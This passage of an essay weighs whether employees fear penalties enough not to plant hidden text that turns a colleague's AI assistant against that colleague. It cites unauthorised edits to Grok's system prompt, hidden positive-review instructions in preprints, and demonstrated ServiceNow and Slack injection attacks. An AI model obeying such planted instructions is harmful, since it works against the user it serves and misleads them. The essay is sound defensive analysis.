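Peter Williams, the general manager of a US defence contractor, had far more to lose. According to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, he sold his employer's trade secrets, components for hacking tools, to a Russian broker. The court ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million. If that is about what he earned, a 6% chance of a penalty would deter him only if he considered the penalty as bad as losing more than $21 million.

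None of these three people used an assistant to reach a colleague. In two cases from 2025, people changed text that an AI system read. In February, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A system prompt is the text a developer puts before every conversation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had made the change without approval. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said someone had changed the prompt without authorisation and bypassed its review process. It promised to publish the prompts and have staff monitor the answers around the clock.

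xAI can presumably identify whoever can edit that prompt, so being identifiable did not prevent either change. Both came to light quickly because a very large number of people saw the answers. Only Tom sees the answer that Mara's sentence affects.

The other case involves research papers that carried their authors' names. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia found hidden instructions in 17 preprints by authors at 14 institutions in eight countries. Most were short requests for a positive review, in white text or tiny type, and they would work only if a reviewer gave the paper to an AI assistant. One co-author called the practice inappropriate and planned to withdraw a paper, but a professor involved in another defended it as a check on reviewers who lazily rely on AI.

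This case is the closest to Mara's. The authors had a right to submit text, aimed it at somebody else's assistant and expected few people to look. They also had an excuse ready if anyone did.

These people are in the record because someone caught them. Employees who considered an attack and decided against it don't appear there, so the cases show that being identifiable doesn't deter everyone, but we can't use them to estimate how many people it does deter.

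### Colleagues with less to lose

The penalty deters people least when they have little to lose. Someone who has already resigned can't lose the job, and Mara is in a similar position if she expects the company not to renew her contract. The sentence she wrote can also stay on the page after she leaves. If Tom's assistant reads it then, the company can only sue her, complain to the police or give her a bad reference.

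People who are leaving may also have a grievance. *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence* names disgruntlement as a common motive for sabotage, theft and espionage by insiders, and therefore recommends fair pay, flexible work and supportive managers as protection. Employers can create motives too. In *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors*, researchers varied how call-centre workers were paid across more than 6,500 calls to donors. Paying workers by their rank against one another raised productivity but also caused considerable cheating and sabotage of co-workers.

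A planted employee's verified account leads to the wrong person. In July 2024 KnowBe4, a US company that sells security training, disclosed that it had hired a software engineer who was a North Korean using a stolen American identity. The applicant had passed video interviews and a background check, and the new laptop began loading malware as soon as it arrived. Such a person has little to lose from dismissal, and prosecutors may never reach them. An intruder using Mara's account has even less to fear, because she would be blamed.

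Workers who see AI as a threat to their jobs can gain from an attack in a different way. Writer, which sells AI software to companies, reported in 2025 that 31% of the employees it surveyed admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. This included acts as mild as refusing to use the tools, and Writer has an interest in the subject, so the figure is weak evidence about planted text. But someone who wants an assistant to look unreliable can succeed without stealing anything, just by getting it to make an embarrassing mistake. Colleagues who blame the AI for the mistake will not look for the person who planted the text.

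### The lack of a confirmed case

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an employee planting text in a shared workspace to make a colleague's assistant act against that colleague. AppOmni's ServiceNow ticket attack and PromptArmor's Slack channel attack were demonstrations, and APEX-Harm is a simulation.

How much this silence proves depends on how often a real attack would become public. Suppose that 6% of successful attacks end in a penalty and that one in ten of those reaches the news or a court record. Each attack then has a 0.6% chance of becoming known. The chance that none of n attacks does is

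(1 − 0.006)ⁿ.

The chance of complete silence is 55% for 100 attacks and 5% for 500. On these assumptions, the silence is evidence against many hundreds of successful attacks worldwide, but not against dozens.

Insider fraud often goes undetected for a year, and Lu was sentenced almost six years after his code ran. Assistants that can both read private files and send mail are fairly new in most offices, and an attack made through one this year might not become public until 2027 or later.

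Comparing the lack of reported attacks by colleagues with the record of attacks by outsiders would also be misleading. Nakibly and Babo could count attacks on coding agents because the GitHub projects they searched are public. Researchers can't search thousands of companies' private wikis in the same way, and a company that finds a sentence like Mara's has little reason to publish it.

Deterrence could explain the lack of reported attacks, but so could attacks going unnoticed or employees not having thought of the method yet. A company can get some evidence of whether its own employees would notice an attack by planting a harmless sentence on one of its wiki pages, addressed to any assistant that reads it, and seeing how long it takes someone to report it.
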